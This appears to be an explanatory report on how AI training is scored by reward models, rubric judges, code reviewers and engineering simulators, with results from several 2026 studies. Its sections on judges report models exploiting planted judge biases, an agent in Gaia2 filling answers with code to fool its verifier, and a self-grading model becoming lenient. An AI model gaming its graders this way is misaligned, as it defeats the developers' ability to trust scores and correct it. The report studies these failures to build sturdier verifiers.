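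A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The best true gain from searches of up to 8,192 answers closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest model, $\log M$ itself fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Growth in proportion to the data fitted very badly. The researchers haven't tested their law with human preferences or actual reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a company with far more computing power also needs far more preference data to benefit from that power.

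### Planting known biases in a judge

Judges with rubrics are much stronger than the reward models of 2022, but they still have biases, and in ordinary training nobody knows exactly which. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted known biases by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. It used the score without the bonus to measure quality.

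The small model in training learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Its training score then kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. These are the results for instruction following, where the model scored 31.7 on a separate benchmark before training:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Link with good answers early in training | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
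|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The second column is an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones. Exploitation began sooner when the feature was more common in good answers, presumably because ordinary training was already making that feature more frequent. The three medical runs in which exploitation occurred fit the same pattern. Self-praise did the most damage but took the longest to appear, so a developer who tested this judge for 300 steps would have concluded that it was safe.

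Scoring with a different language-model judge didn't always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of replies, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly above its score before training and two points above the model trained without a bonus. The researchers suggest the Arena-Hard judge may also favour these features. The planted bonus was large and simple, so these runs don't show how quickly models exploit the subtler biases of ordinary judges.

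### What a held-out panel reveals

Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges with no planted flaws. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B grading its answers against rubrics. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The panel took no part in training, so any gap between its score and the training judge's score came from the training judge's errors.

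Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to the training judge, and worked out what share of them all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
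| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge's error rate on ordinary answers can greatly understate its error rate on the answers a model learns to give. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about one criterion in ten at the start, but by the end of training about two thirds of the new credits were wrong. The most common error was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Both training judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other judge.

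The training score didn't show when to stop training. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose almost to the end, but the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A panel can identify the peak, but it is expensive because three leading models have to check every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model when the rubric was removed. This gap narrowed as the model learned to write such answers without the rubric, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

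A panel that uses the same rubric can't find errors in the rubric. After the model was trained with the stronger judge on medical questions, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

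The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is almost impossible to list every way an answer could mislead, whereas the facts it should mention are fairly easy to list. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. No people compared the answers, and the panel's judgement without a rubric has biases too, but the rise in incorrect claims suggests that the decline was more than a matter of taste.

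### A judge that failed and a judge that held

Some exploits are much stranger than padding. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in a simulated phone, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a list of reference actions. A program checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges whether the wording of a message is equivalent to the reference.

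An agent trained against an early version of this verifier learned to fill its answers to search questions with increasingly complicated code. The judge accepted these answers even though it was given the reference. Search tasks were especially vulnerable because the verifier checked only the final message. Adding a general check on message style stopped the exploit, and the researchers saw no further hacking in follow-up experiments. They give no figures for how long those experiments ran, so longer training might still produce other exploits.

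A verifier that combined exact checks with a judge had a precision of 99% on 450 runs that people had labelled, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. Developers can therefore strengthen a judge by using exact checks to reduce what it has to decide.

The access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues supports the same idea. The flawed verifier that the model exploited with extra facts was a fixed formula. The researchers also trained a model with a language-model judge that only identified which facts an explanation cited, while a program did the rest of the scoring. The true score reached 0.865, about the same as with exact scoring. This was a single run, but it shows that a learned judge can hold up over 150 training steps when its task is narrow.

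The judge's scores had initially averaged 0.884, when the true average was 0.731. This did no measurable harm because the training algorithm compares attempts with one another, so overrating them all equally doesn't affect the comparison. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a verifier gives the worse of two answers a higher score. They wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and had each verifier score them. The judge ranked about 9% of pairs wrongly and the flawed formula about 21%. A verifier that checked only the final decision ranked 50% wrongly, the same rate as random guessing.

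This test takes little compute and needs no training run. In the researchers' main experiments, it predicted fairly well which verifiers would do harm, and overgenerous verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones with the same rate of ranking errors. The damage was much smaller when the researchers repeated the work with other software and models, though overgenerous verifiers were still more harmful. A bigger limitation is that somebody has to think of the bad answers in advance, and few people would have included the code-filled messages from Gaia2.

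### A different reviewer or more effort?

A developer who wants a more reliable judge can have the same model reason for longer or bring in another model. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared three Claude models as reviewers of 90 AI-written patches for the Django web framework. All the patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as right, based mainly on the stronger SWE-ABS tests. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests.

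| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Right patches rejected at high effort | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 | 12.0 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 | 0.8 cents |

Every reviewer improved with more effort, but Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. Replacing Opus with Haiku didn't help either, since Haiku at high effort caught 27 of the wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus at medium effort.

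Using two reviewers and rejecting a patch if either objects gives a better result. Haiku at high effort caught five wrong patches that Opus had missed at medium effort, for a total of 34. A second review by Opus at high effort would have added only two, at about 15 times the cost. Once Opus had reviewed these patches at medium effort, adding a different model therefore helped more than adding effort, though only by three patches. The second reviewer would also reject a few more correct patches.

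The two models also tended to catch the same wrong patches. Haiku caught only five of the 26 that Opus missed, but would have caught about 13 if their errors had been independent. All three reviewers come from one company, so a reviewer from another company might add more, but Shen and colleagues didn't test one.

The acceptance rates may make the reviewers look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a later analysis by a language model found that the problem report didn't require the behaviour that the failing test checked. In more than a third of the reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect but passed the patch anyway, which may have been a reasonable decision. Without those 32 patches, too few remain to show clearly that any of the models reviews better at high effort than at low effort.

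This was a mild test, because the agents that wrote these patches had not been trained against these reviewers. Even so, if one patch in six is wrong before review, about one in eleven is still wrong after Opus reviews them at medium effort.

### What decides whether a verifier holds

The need for a verifier independent of the model in training is clearest when one model does both jobs. Dash and colleagues let a model write replies and grade them, so it could earn a higher reward either by writing better or by grading more leniently. In the simplest version it became too lenient, and its IFEval score fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. Labelled examples, several votes per requirement and a penalty for generous grading prevented the collapse. The best repaired run reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a gain of about three points. Training with a separate judge gained eleven points, but ran for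 longer. A separate judge can still miss the same errors as the model, and a held-out panel can fail to catch the judge's mistakes for the same reason.

A more accurate judge helps a great deal, but the rubric limits how much it can help. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, overall quality, assessed without a rubric, fell by about 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by about one point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.7 and 0.3 points. The better judge removed more than half of the harm in both subjects, but the model still ended up worse than it started in all four runs.

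How accurate a learned verifier needs to be depends on how much a model is optimised against it. A verifier that reliably picks the best of ten answers may fail after a few hundred training steps, and when it fails depends on biases its developers may not know about. A held-out check during training is therefore more useful than a single accuracy measurement beforehand.

Access to a reference answer probably makes the biggest difference, because comparing two answers is much easier than judging one alone, and VeriFree can then do without a judge. The Gaia2 agent showed that a reference answer isn't a complete defence, and the tasks where learned verifiers would be most valuable, such as writing a new treatment plan or research proposal, usually don't have one. For those tasks, developers have to rely on an accurate, separate judge and stop training when scores on an independent check stop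 improving, which limits how much computing they can usefully use.

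## How well do simulators score engineering designs?

A simulator can score a bridge or optical chip design that nobody has thought of before, without needing a reference answer or a judge that might be swayed by good writing. The score still depends on the equations, checks and targets that people choose.

### From a shape to a score

Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSDESIGNBENCH*, gave AI agents 26 tasks in designing devices for optical chips, which process light instead of electric current. One of the simplest is a right-angled bend in a waveguide, a narrow strip that guides light across the chip. The agent's drawing becomes a score in five steps:

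1. The agent submits the outline of the bend as a polygon with between 12 and 2,000 corners. The task fixes the materials, the thickness and the points where light enters and leaves.
2. A program rejects any outline that crosses itself, leaves the permitted area or doesn't connect to both ends.
3. The simulator divides space into small cells and uses Maxwell's equations to calculate how the electric and magnetic fields in each cell change over a tiny step of time. It repeats this until almost no light remains inside.
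4. Another program checks the simulation itself. A bend can't create light, so if more comes out than went in, the calculation has failed.
5. If $T$ is the share of light that gets through, the loss in decibels is $J = -10\log_{10}T$. The target is 96% transmission, a loss of about 0.18 decibels.

The grid in step 3 is a compromise between accuracy and computing time. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and requires about twice as many time steps, so the simulation takes about 16 times as much computation. Developers usually choose a grid that is accurate enough for ordinary designs, but it may be too coarse for the unusual designs that a long search finds.

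To compare different tasks, the benchmark converts each result into a score between 0 and 1:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + J/c}$$

Here $J$ is the quantity to minimise and $c$ is a reference value for the task, so a design that matches the reference scores 0.5. An invalid design scores 0.

### One device from specification to final grade

A harder task is to design a device that separates four wavelengths of light. The device uses ring resonators, which are waveguides bent into closed loops. Each ring picks up only wavelengths that fit around the loop a whole number of times. Four filters, each with two rings, sit along a shared waveguide, and each filter sends one wavelength to its own output. Every ring has an electric heater, because warming silicon slightly shifts the wavelengths that the ring picks up.

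The specification combines several branches of physics:

| Type of requirement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hard constraints | Parts are wide enough and far enough apart to manufacture; all eight heaters have their own wiring; total power is at most 200 milliwatts; every ring is within 5 degrees of its set temperature |
| Performance targets | Each channel is within 0.15 nanometres of its assigned wavelength; about half of its light or more reaches the right output; at most 1.6% leaks into any other |
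| Objective $J$ | A weighted sum of errors in wavelength, bandwidth and temperature, plus penalties for power, size and wiring |

GPT-6 Astra had two hours and up to 40 trial evaluations. An early design overheated, so the agent made the heaters wider. The sixth trial was the first to pass every hard constraint. The agent then gave the two rings in each pair slightly different sizes, so that they would have fewer unwanted wavelengths in common:

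| Trial | $J$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (first valid design) | 2.584 | 0.40 |
| 8 (rings of different sizes) | 0.944 | 0.65 |
| 16 (submitted design) | 0.315 | 0.85 |

For the final grade, a fresh copy of the evaluator received only the Python file that generates the design. It rebuilt the layout, repeated every check and recalculated the score without using any numbers the agent had produced. The result matched trial 16.

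This procedure makes it hard to forge a result, but the final grader runs the same simulation as the trials, so it isn't a held-out check. A design that exploited an error in the simulator would get the same inflated score both times.

### Valid designs that miss their targets

In 16 of the 26 tasks the agent chooses its own design, and in the other ten it has to reproduce a device from a published paper. A design passes if it is valid and comes within 5% of every performance target. These are the results for all 11 combinations of model and agent software:

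| Model | Mean score | Open-ended tasks passed (of 16) | Published devices passed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.474 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.397 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.395 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.335 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.321 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.252 | 2 | 2 |
| Muse Wonder | 0.242 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 1 | 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.222 | 1 | 2 |
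| GLM 5.3 Flash (maximum effort) | 0.151 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (high effort) | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design for all 16 open-ended tasks but met all the targets on only two. The weakest configuration produced two valid designs. A high score doesn't guarantee a pass, because $J$ adds up many errors while a pass requires meeting every target. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 0.75 on three open-ended tasks, so at least one of those designs missed a target.

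The pass rate may be low partly because some tasks have targets that no design can meet together. Experts confirmed that every open-ended task has at least one valid design, but not that any design can meet all of the task's targets. Impossible targets are less likely for the published devices, because agents had to match the performance reported in the original papers. All 110 attempts at these devices were valid, yet no configuration passed more than three of the ten. After 30 trials, GPT-6 Astra's waveguide crossing still lost about 3% of the light, while the target allowed less than 1%. Agents sometimes beat the published performance. Gemini 4 Argon's beam splitter scored 0.705, where 0.5 equals the original.

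More time and trials helped a weak model somewhat. With twice the time and 60 trials instead of 40, GLM 5.3 Flash raised its open-ended score from 0.098 to 0.150 and its valid designs from three to six. But on the waveguide bend, it used 60 trials instead of five and produced a worse design. Results on single tasks also vary widely between runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.13, 0.08 and 0.34 in three runs on the wavelength-separating device, and 0.80 in a run with different agent software.

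### When a cheaper design earns nothing

*PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the everyday work of electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineers. Each of its 85 tasks comes with a folder of drawings, spreadsheets, emails and outdated revisions that the agent has to sort through. In one task, the agent routes cable trays, power lines, cooling pipes and sprinklers above 128 equipment cabinets, and any serious collision gives it a score of zero.

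Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish, with rubrics that a language model applies. For most of the other 41, a program scores each item in the design by

$$s = 0.4\,p + 0.6\,G\,O'$$

where $p$ is the share of constraints met and $G$ is 1 if the item meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. $O'$ measures how far the design improves on a plain one that follows the rules. When the aim is to cut costs, the grader divides a proven lower limit on the cost of any compliant design by the actual cost. It then rescales the result so that the plain design gets 0 and a design at the limit gets 1.

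Suppose an electrical design has 20 constraints, a plain compliant version costs $100,000, and no compliant version can cost less than $80,000 (invented numbers):

| Design | Cost | Constraints met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $100,000 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Improved | $90,000 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Best possible | $80,000 | 20 | 1.00 |
| One cable dangerously thin | $70,000 | 19 | 0.38 |

The last design is the cheapest, but it scores lower than the plain one because savings don't count when a design violates a hard constraint. Without $G$, an agent could raise its score by leaving out whatever makes a design safe.

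This rule greatly affects the results. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, averaged 50.6% across the 85 tasks. On the 41 tasks that engineers and AI agents built together, its design items met an average of 91% of their constraints, including soft ones such as documentation, but only 41.3% of the items met every hard constraint. Small failure rates compound. An item with nine independent hard constraints, each met with a probability of 91%, would meet them all only 43% of the time. A rubric that averaged the constraints would make these designs look nearly finished, even though more than half of the items had a safety or feasibility fault.

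### Building a grader by attacking it

Writing a task like this by hand takes an engineer a long time. Han and colleagues built the 41 shared tasks with less expert labour by giving most of the construction to AI agents:

1. An engineer describes the situation, the available documents, the goal, the constraints and how someone could verify the result.
2. A "creator" agent finds real engineering documents with suitable licences. It assembles the project folder, then writes the task, a reference solution and a grader with about 20 constraints.
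3. A "solver" agent tries the task, typically three times, without seeing the grader or the reference solution.
4. If the solver does too well, the creator reads the record of its attempts, looks for any shortcut it found and makes the task harder.
5. A separate audit checks the reference solution. Engineers then review the whole package and often add difficulties of their own.

This resembles the attack-and-repair loop that Zeng and colleagues used for command-line tasks, but their loop keeps a repair only if honest solutions still pass, while this one mainly keeps tasks that the solver fails. A solver can fail because the engineering is hard or because the grader is wrong, so choosing tasks this way also favours graders that reject good designs. The audit and the engineers have to catch those cases, and Han and colleagues don't report how many errors remained afterwards.

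The 50.6% score doesn't estimate how much ordinary engineering work AI can do, because the selection left out tasks that Claude Opus 5 found easy. Claude Opus 5 served as both creator and solver. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the rubric items, including those for its own work. This probably matters less, because Gemini 4 Argon agreed with 95.5% of its verdicts on the same work, and the comparison suggested that Claude Opus 5.5 was biased towards its own answers by only about two points.

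### Training a model against a simulator

*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) used a simulator to train a model as well as test it. The model designs instruments that direct neutron beams at materials to study their structure. In the main training task, it chooses the entrance width, exit width and coating of a tube that guides the beam. The width and spread of the resulting beam must each come within 5% of those from a hidden design. The simulator traces 100,000 neutron paths in about 33 milliseconds, so an ordinary processor core can score about 30 designs a second.

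A design earns 0.25 for each of three basic requirements: settings within the permitted range, a simulation that runs, and enough detected neutrons to measure. A design that meets all three earns

$$R = 0.75 + 0.25\,\min(r, 2), \qquad r = \frac{\text{permitted error}}{\text{largest error}}$$

If the permitted error is 5%, a design off by 10% scores 0.875, one off by 5% scores 1, and one within 2.5% scores the maximum of 1.25.

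This partial credit was essential, because a group of attempts that all earn the same reward teaches the model nothing. When the reward was simply pass or fail, only about 4% of groups typically contained any difference, compared with well over half under the graded reward. The model trained on pass or fail solved 16.7% of new instances, while the one trained with partial credit solved 76.7%. Several other methods provide useful comparisons:

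| Method | New instances solved |
|---|---|
| Small model (Qwen3-8B) before training | 11.3% |
| Small model after training | 76.7% |
| Conventional search with the same number of simulations | 13.3% |
| Conventional search with three times as many | 73.7% |
| Optics formula alone | 27.7% |
| Optics formula, then search with the same number of simulations | 81.0% |
| Leading models without this training | 98–99% |

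Using only the simulator's scores, the small model learned to do about as well as a search program that starts from the right optics formula. This is good evidence that a model can learn a useful skill from a simulator, but the task has only three adjustable settings and the leading models could already do it. A conventional search with triple the budget did nearly as well. A second training run reached 69.0%, and training also improved results on three similar tasks, with one run each.

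The researchers had first tried rejection sampling, which keeps a model's successful attempts and trains it to imitate them. On an earlier version of the environment, this lowered the share of instances solved from 40.3% to 31.3%. Ding and Do suggest that successful attempts show only what to do in situations the model already handles, and the same move can be wrong elsewhere. Reinforcement learning also covered situations from failed attempts. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because the environment was mislabelling part of its feedback during the imitation runs, and the researchers didn't repeat those runs after fixing the error.

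Longer training didn't reliably help. The model solved 50.0% of a separate set of instances after 120 updates, 73.0% after 220 and 56.7% after 340, while its training reward kept rising. As with the learned medical judges, the training reward alone wouldn't have shown when to stop.

### Tasks that need no design

An accurate simulator can't make up for a badly posed task. The instructions for an earlier version of the neutron-guide task stated the two limits that determined the answer, so a short rule that copied those numbers solved 96.3% of instances without any designing. Training on that version raised the small model's success rate from 18.0% to 98.7%, which seemed an even better result. The simulator had scored every design correctly, but the success rate was a misleading measure of design skill.

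Ding and Do rejected three other task designs as training material. The first had targets so low that untrained models passed 80–93% of the time. In the second, a simple rule for reading the answer from the prompt solved 56% of instances. The third required a curved guide that filters out some neutrons, but in a quarter of its instances the hidden design filtered nothing, so any sufficiently transparent guide would pass.

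The researchers now try to solve every new kind of task without a model. They submit fixed designs, apply rules that copy numbers from the instructions, and try each instance's solution on all the others. They reject the task if a copying rule works or if a single fixed design might solve more than 20% of instances. Like mutation testing for test suites, this checks tasks using answers that ought to fail. The check can miss faulty tasks. The faulty filtering task passed at first because many different designs exploited it and no single one succeeded often. The researchers found the problem by looking at which designs had passed.

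### Simulations that run but give wrong answers

Someone also has to build the simulation, and in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) asked agents to build models of factories. These models jump from one event to the next, such as a machine finishing a part or a vehicle arriving, instead of solving equations on a grid. They estimate quantities like output per hour. The agents worked in SimuLean, an open-source simulator that provides tested components for machines, buffers and vehicles.

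Claude Opus 5.5 built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts, typically in about two minutes. A valid model's output and machine use had to be within 5% of a reference model's, and its waiting times and stock levels within 15%. Of the 15 failed attempts, two reached a usage limit. In the other 13, the model ran without warning but gave wrong answers.

People make the same kind of mistake. One of the researchers built two of the models by hand and, in both, entered an average time in a field meant for a rate. If the average time is 3.3 minutes per part, this mistake gives a rate of 3.3 parts per minute, so the simulated machine finishes a part every 18 seconds. The factory model still runs normally, but it greatly overstates the machine's speed.

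An automatic check that a model builds and runs can't detect such errors. In one comparison, agents produced 24 valid models out of 27 with this check and 23 out of 27 without it. Only comparison with the reference models exposed every silent error, but this method, like generated tests, requires somebody to have a trustworthy answer first.

Reference models can be wrong too. The researchers had the agent rebuild a published model of a robotic welding workshop, once in SimuLean and once from scratch in Python. Comparing these versions with the original, which experts had built, revealed an error in the original. After the researchers corrected the error, the agent's models agreed with the corrected model to within 1%. Comparing two models from different sources can reveal errors in either, but not a mistake that both inherit from the same description of the workshop.

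This suggests that agents can already write simulations of moderately complicated systems when someone can check the results. To test the underlying simulator, SimuLean, the researchers compared its results with 15 exact values from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Twelve results fell within the expected statistical error, and the other three were within 0.5%. Such comparisons can show that software solves simple cases correctly, but a real factory or optical chip has interactions that nobody has a formula for.

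### Fast approximations and where they fail

A neutron simulation takes a fraction of a second, but GPT-6 Astra averaged only about 25 trials in two hours on the optical chips. Engineers who want to compare millions of designs often train a model, called a surrogate model, on past simulations to predict the results of new ones. It can be thousands of times faster than the simulator, but it is usually reliable only for designs similar to those it was trained on.

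Suppose an engineer wants the shallowest, and therefore lightest, beam that bends by no more than 2 millimetres. Stiffness grows with the cube of depth, so in this invented example a beam of depth $h$ millimetres bends by $(200/h)^3$ millimetres. The engineer simulates depths of 200, 250 and 300 millimetres and fits a quadratic curve through the results:

| Depth | Predicted bending | Simulated bending |
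|---|---|---|
| 225 mm | 0.72 mm | 0.70 mm |
| 275 mm | 0.37 mm | 0.38 mm |
| 137 mm (the optimiser's choice) | 2.0 mm | 3.1 mm |

Tests at depths of 225 and 275 millimetres would suggest that the approximation is accurate to within 4%. But the optimiser searches for the shallowest beam that is stiff enough according to the curve, so it moves out of the tested range to a depth where the curve overestimates the stiffness of a beam that is too weak. Errors in the other direction don't have this effect, because the optimiser won't choose a beam that looks weaker than it is.

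The usual remedy is to run the full simulator on the winning design, add the result to the training data and search again. In this example, a cubic curve through all four points gives a depth of 162 millimetres, where the beam bends by 1.9 millimetres. That is safe and slightly deeper than the true minimum of 159 millimetres. A single correction is enough with one variable, but one of the optical tasks has 180 heater settings to choose together. Even a large set of simulations would leave most combinations untested, so the search may keep finding new errors.

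Ding and Do measured the same selection effect with random errors in a full simulator. Their simulator samples neutron paths at random, but the grader uses the same random numbers every time it scores a given instance. An agent that keeps adjusting a design until it passes may therefore stop at one that is slightly outside the permitted error and passes only because of those particular numbers. When Ding and Do simulated 230 passing designs again with three new sets of random numbers, 80% passed all three times and 5% failed all three. Overall, 88% of the repeat tests passed, which would reduce the trained model's success rate from 77% to about 67%, not counting near misses that might have passed with different numbers. Most of the failures were close to the limit, so the original scoring exaggerated the designs' success only modestly.

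Physical laws can expose some larger errors without a reference answer. The optical benchmark rejects results in which a passive device emits more light than it receives. For two of its tasks, NeutronGym rejects any beam more than 10% brighter than the source could supply through the instrument's openings. These checks can miss errors caused by wrong material properties, because the results may still be physically possible. Running the full simulator on the winning design won't reveal those errors either, since it uses the same properties.

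## Do designs that win in simulation work when built?

Engineers usually build something and measure it to find errors that a simulator repeats on every run. The optical-chip and neutron benchmarks don't include that step. When people have built designs produced by computer search, the results have ranged from an antenna that passed its tests and flew in space to a set of proteins, about nine in ten of which failed to bind their targets.

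### Five sources of error

Suppose software predicts that a steel shelf will bend by 2.00 millimetres under a load, and the finished shelf bends by 2.20 (an invented example). The difference could come from any of these:

- **Numerical error.** The software solves its equations only approximately, on a grid or in small steps of time.
- **Wrong parameters.** The steel is less stiff than the value somebody typed in.
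- **Missing physics.** The model treats the wall as rigid, but the fixings give a little.
- **Manufacturing variation.** The shelf came out thinner than the drawing.
- **Unspecified conditions.** The shelf is in a hot boiler room that nobody mentioned.

Engineers estimate numerical error by repeating the calculation on a finer grid. With many methods, halving the cell width cuts the error to about a quarter, so the error remaining in the finer result is about a third of the difference between the two results. If the coarse grid gives 1.88 millimetres and the finer one 1.97, the difference is 0.09, the remaining error is about 0.03, and the best estimate is 2.00.

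Engineers account for variation in parameters and manufacturing by measuring the range of real values and rerunning the simulation across it. A shelf's bending is inversely proportional to the cube of its thickness, so a shelf 1% too thin bends about 3% more.

Rerunning the same model can't reveal missing physics or a condition that nobody specified. A more detailed model or an experiment may expose the missing physics, but somebody has to think of the unspecified condition or find out about it later.

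### Verification, validation and NASA's standard

To engineers, verifying a simulation code means checking that it solves its equations correctly, which is a narrower meaning of "verification" than scoring an answer. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira did this by comparing factory simulations with exact results for waiting lines. Validating a model means checking that its equations describe the real object, which requires measurements.

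A validation test has to allow for the errors that engineers already know about. They often combine these into a single uncertainty:

$$u = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_{\text{meas}}^2}$$

The three terms are the uncertainties from the numerical method, the inputs and the measurement. If they are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.02 millimetres for the shelf, $u$ is 0.07 millimetres. The shelf bent 0.20 millimetres more than predicted, nearly three times $u$, so the model is probably missing something. If the difference had been 0.05 millimetres, the model would have passed, but the test could not have shown that the model was accurate to better than about 0.07 millimetres. A pass also applies only to shelves like the one measured, and a search for unusual designs soon moves away from those.

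NASA's rules for simulations grew out of the 2003 Columbia space shuttle disaster. According to NASA, the accident investigators called for the whole agency to improve how it develops, documents and operates models. The original standard, NASA-STD-7009, covered areas including verification, validation, uncertainty, training and reporting to decision makers (NASA, 2010). Whether a model had to meet the standard depended on the risk of its intended use, and at the time each programme could choose whether to adopt the standard.

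The current version is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). According to ESRD, which sells simulation software, the standard requires teams to rate credibility from 0 to 4, both for a model's general capability and for particular results. A well-tested antenna code could rate highly on capability while one of its results rated poorly because somebody had guessed the inputs. The ratings describe how mature the process was, so an engineer can't tell even from a 4 how many millimetres off a prediction might be. NASA's revised handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

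### What searches find in a flawed simulator

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. Several of these searches had found a flaw in a simulator or a gap in the specification:

| Goal | What the search found | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that swim | Twitching small body parts very fast | Numerical errors added energy |
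| Soft robots that move | Bodies with very few cells, which vibrated across the floor | The simulator took longer time steps for small bodies, so they sank into the floor and it pushed them out |
| Braking a landing aircraft | A force so large that the stored number rolled over to zero | The program couldn't store such large numbers |
| Low-energy arrangements of carbon | Every atom at the same point | The physics model allowed it |
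| A better lens system | A lens more than 20 metres thick | Nobody had set a size limit |

The swimming creatures exploited a well-known weakness of Euler's method, a simple way to calculate motion in small steps. If a part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, with angular frequency $\omega$, and each step lasts a time $h$, the basic form of the method multiplies the energy of the motion by

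$$1 + (\omega h)^2$$

at every step. When $\omega h$ is 0.01, a thousand steps add about 10% to the energy, which somebody testing ordinary movements might never notice. A part that twitches ten times as fast gains energy by a factor of about 21,000 over the same thousand steps. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough for every motion its developers tried and still reward a creature for a motion they didn't try.

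Repairing a simulator after each exploit worked in some cases. Once the swimming and jumping bugs were fixed, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. In the carbon project, the physicists changed their model so that atoms could not overlap, but the search produced another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

These stories don't show how often searches exploit simulators, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of the most striking from 90 submissions. They also over-represent obvious failures. A 20-metre lens is easy to reject, but a wing whose drag the simulator underestimates by 3% would probably look like a success until somebody tested it in a wind tunnel.

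Testing candidates on real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but the designs may still depend on the test conditions. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues retell, Adrian Thompson used evolution to set the connections inside a reconfigurable chip so it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. Thompson also disabled some parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, and performance got worse, apparently because the circuit was using electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts.

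Thompson's score was accurate for one chip at one temperature. If the goal was a design that would work on any chip of that type, the score was unreliable because chips vary in manufacture and the operating conditions weren't fully specified. Scoring every candidate on several chips at several temperatures would have lowered this circuit's score, but made the search much slower.

### The antenna that flew

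NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed small antennas for three satellites, and an evolutionary search designed one that flew. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe the first version, which had four identical arms of bent wire. They dealt with several sources of the gap before building anything:

- Manufacturing variation: the software simulated each candidate several times with small random changes to the angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.
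- Simulation error: the mission required a gain (signal strength in a given direction) of at least 0 decibels, but the search aimed for 0.5, which is about 12% more power.
- Simplified physics: simulating the whole satellite took too long, so the search treated the surface under the antenna as an endless metal sheet. The researchers then tested the best designs in a simulation with a surface the size and shape of the real one.

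The researchers built the best antenna from each of two versions of the search and published measurements for one. In a test chamber, its gain met the requirements, but a measure of reflected signal was slightly above the limit. They attributed the excess to a mismatch with the test equipment and expected it to disappear in proper use.

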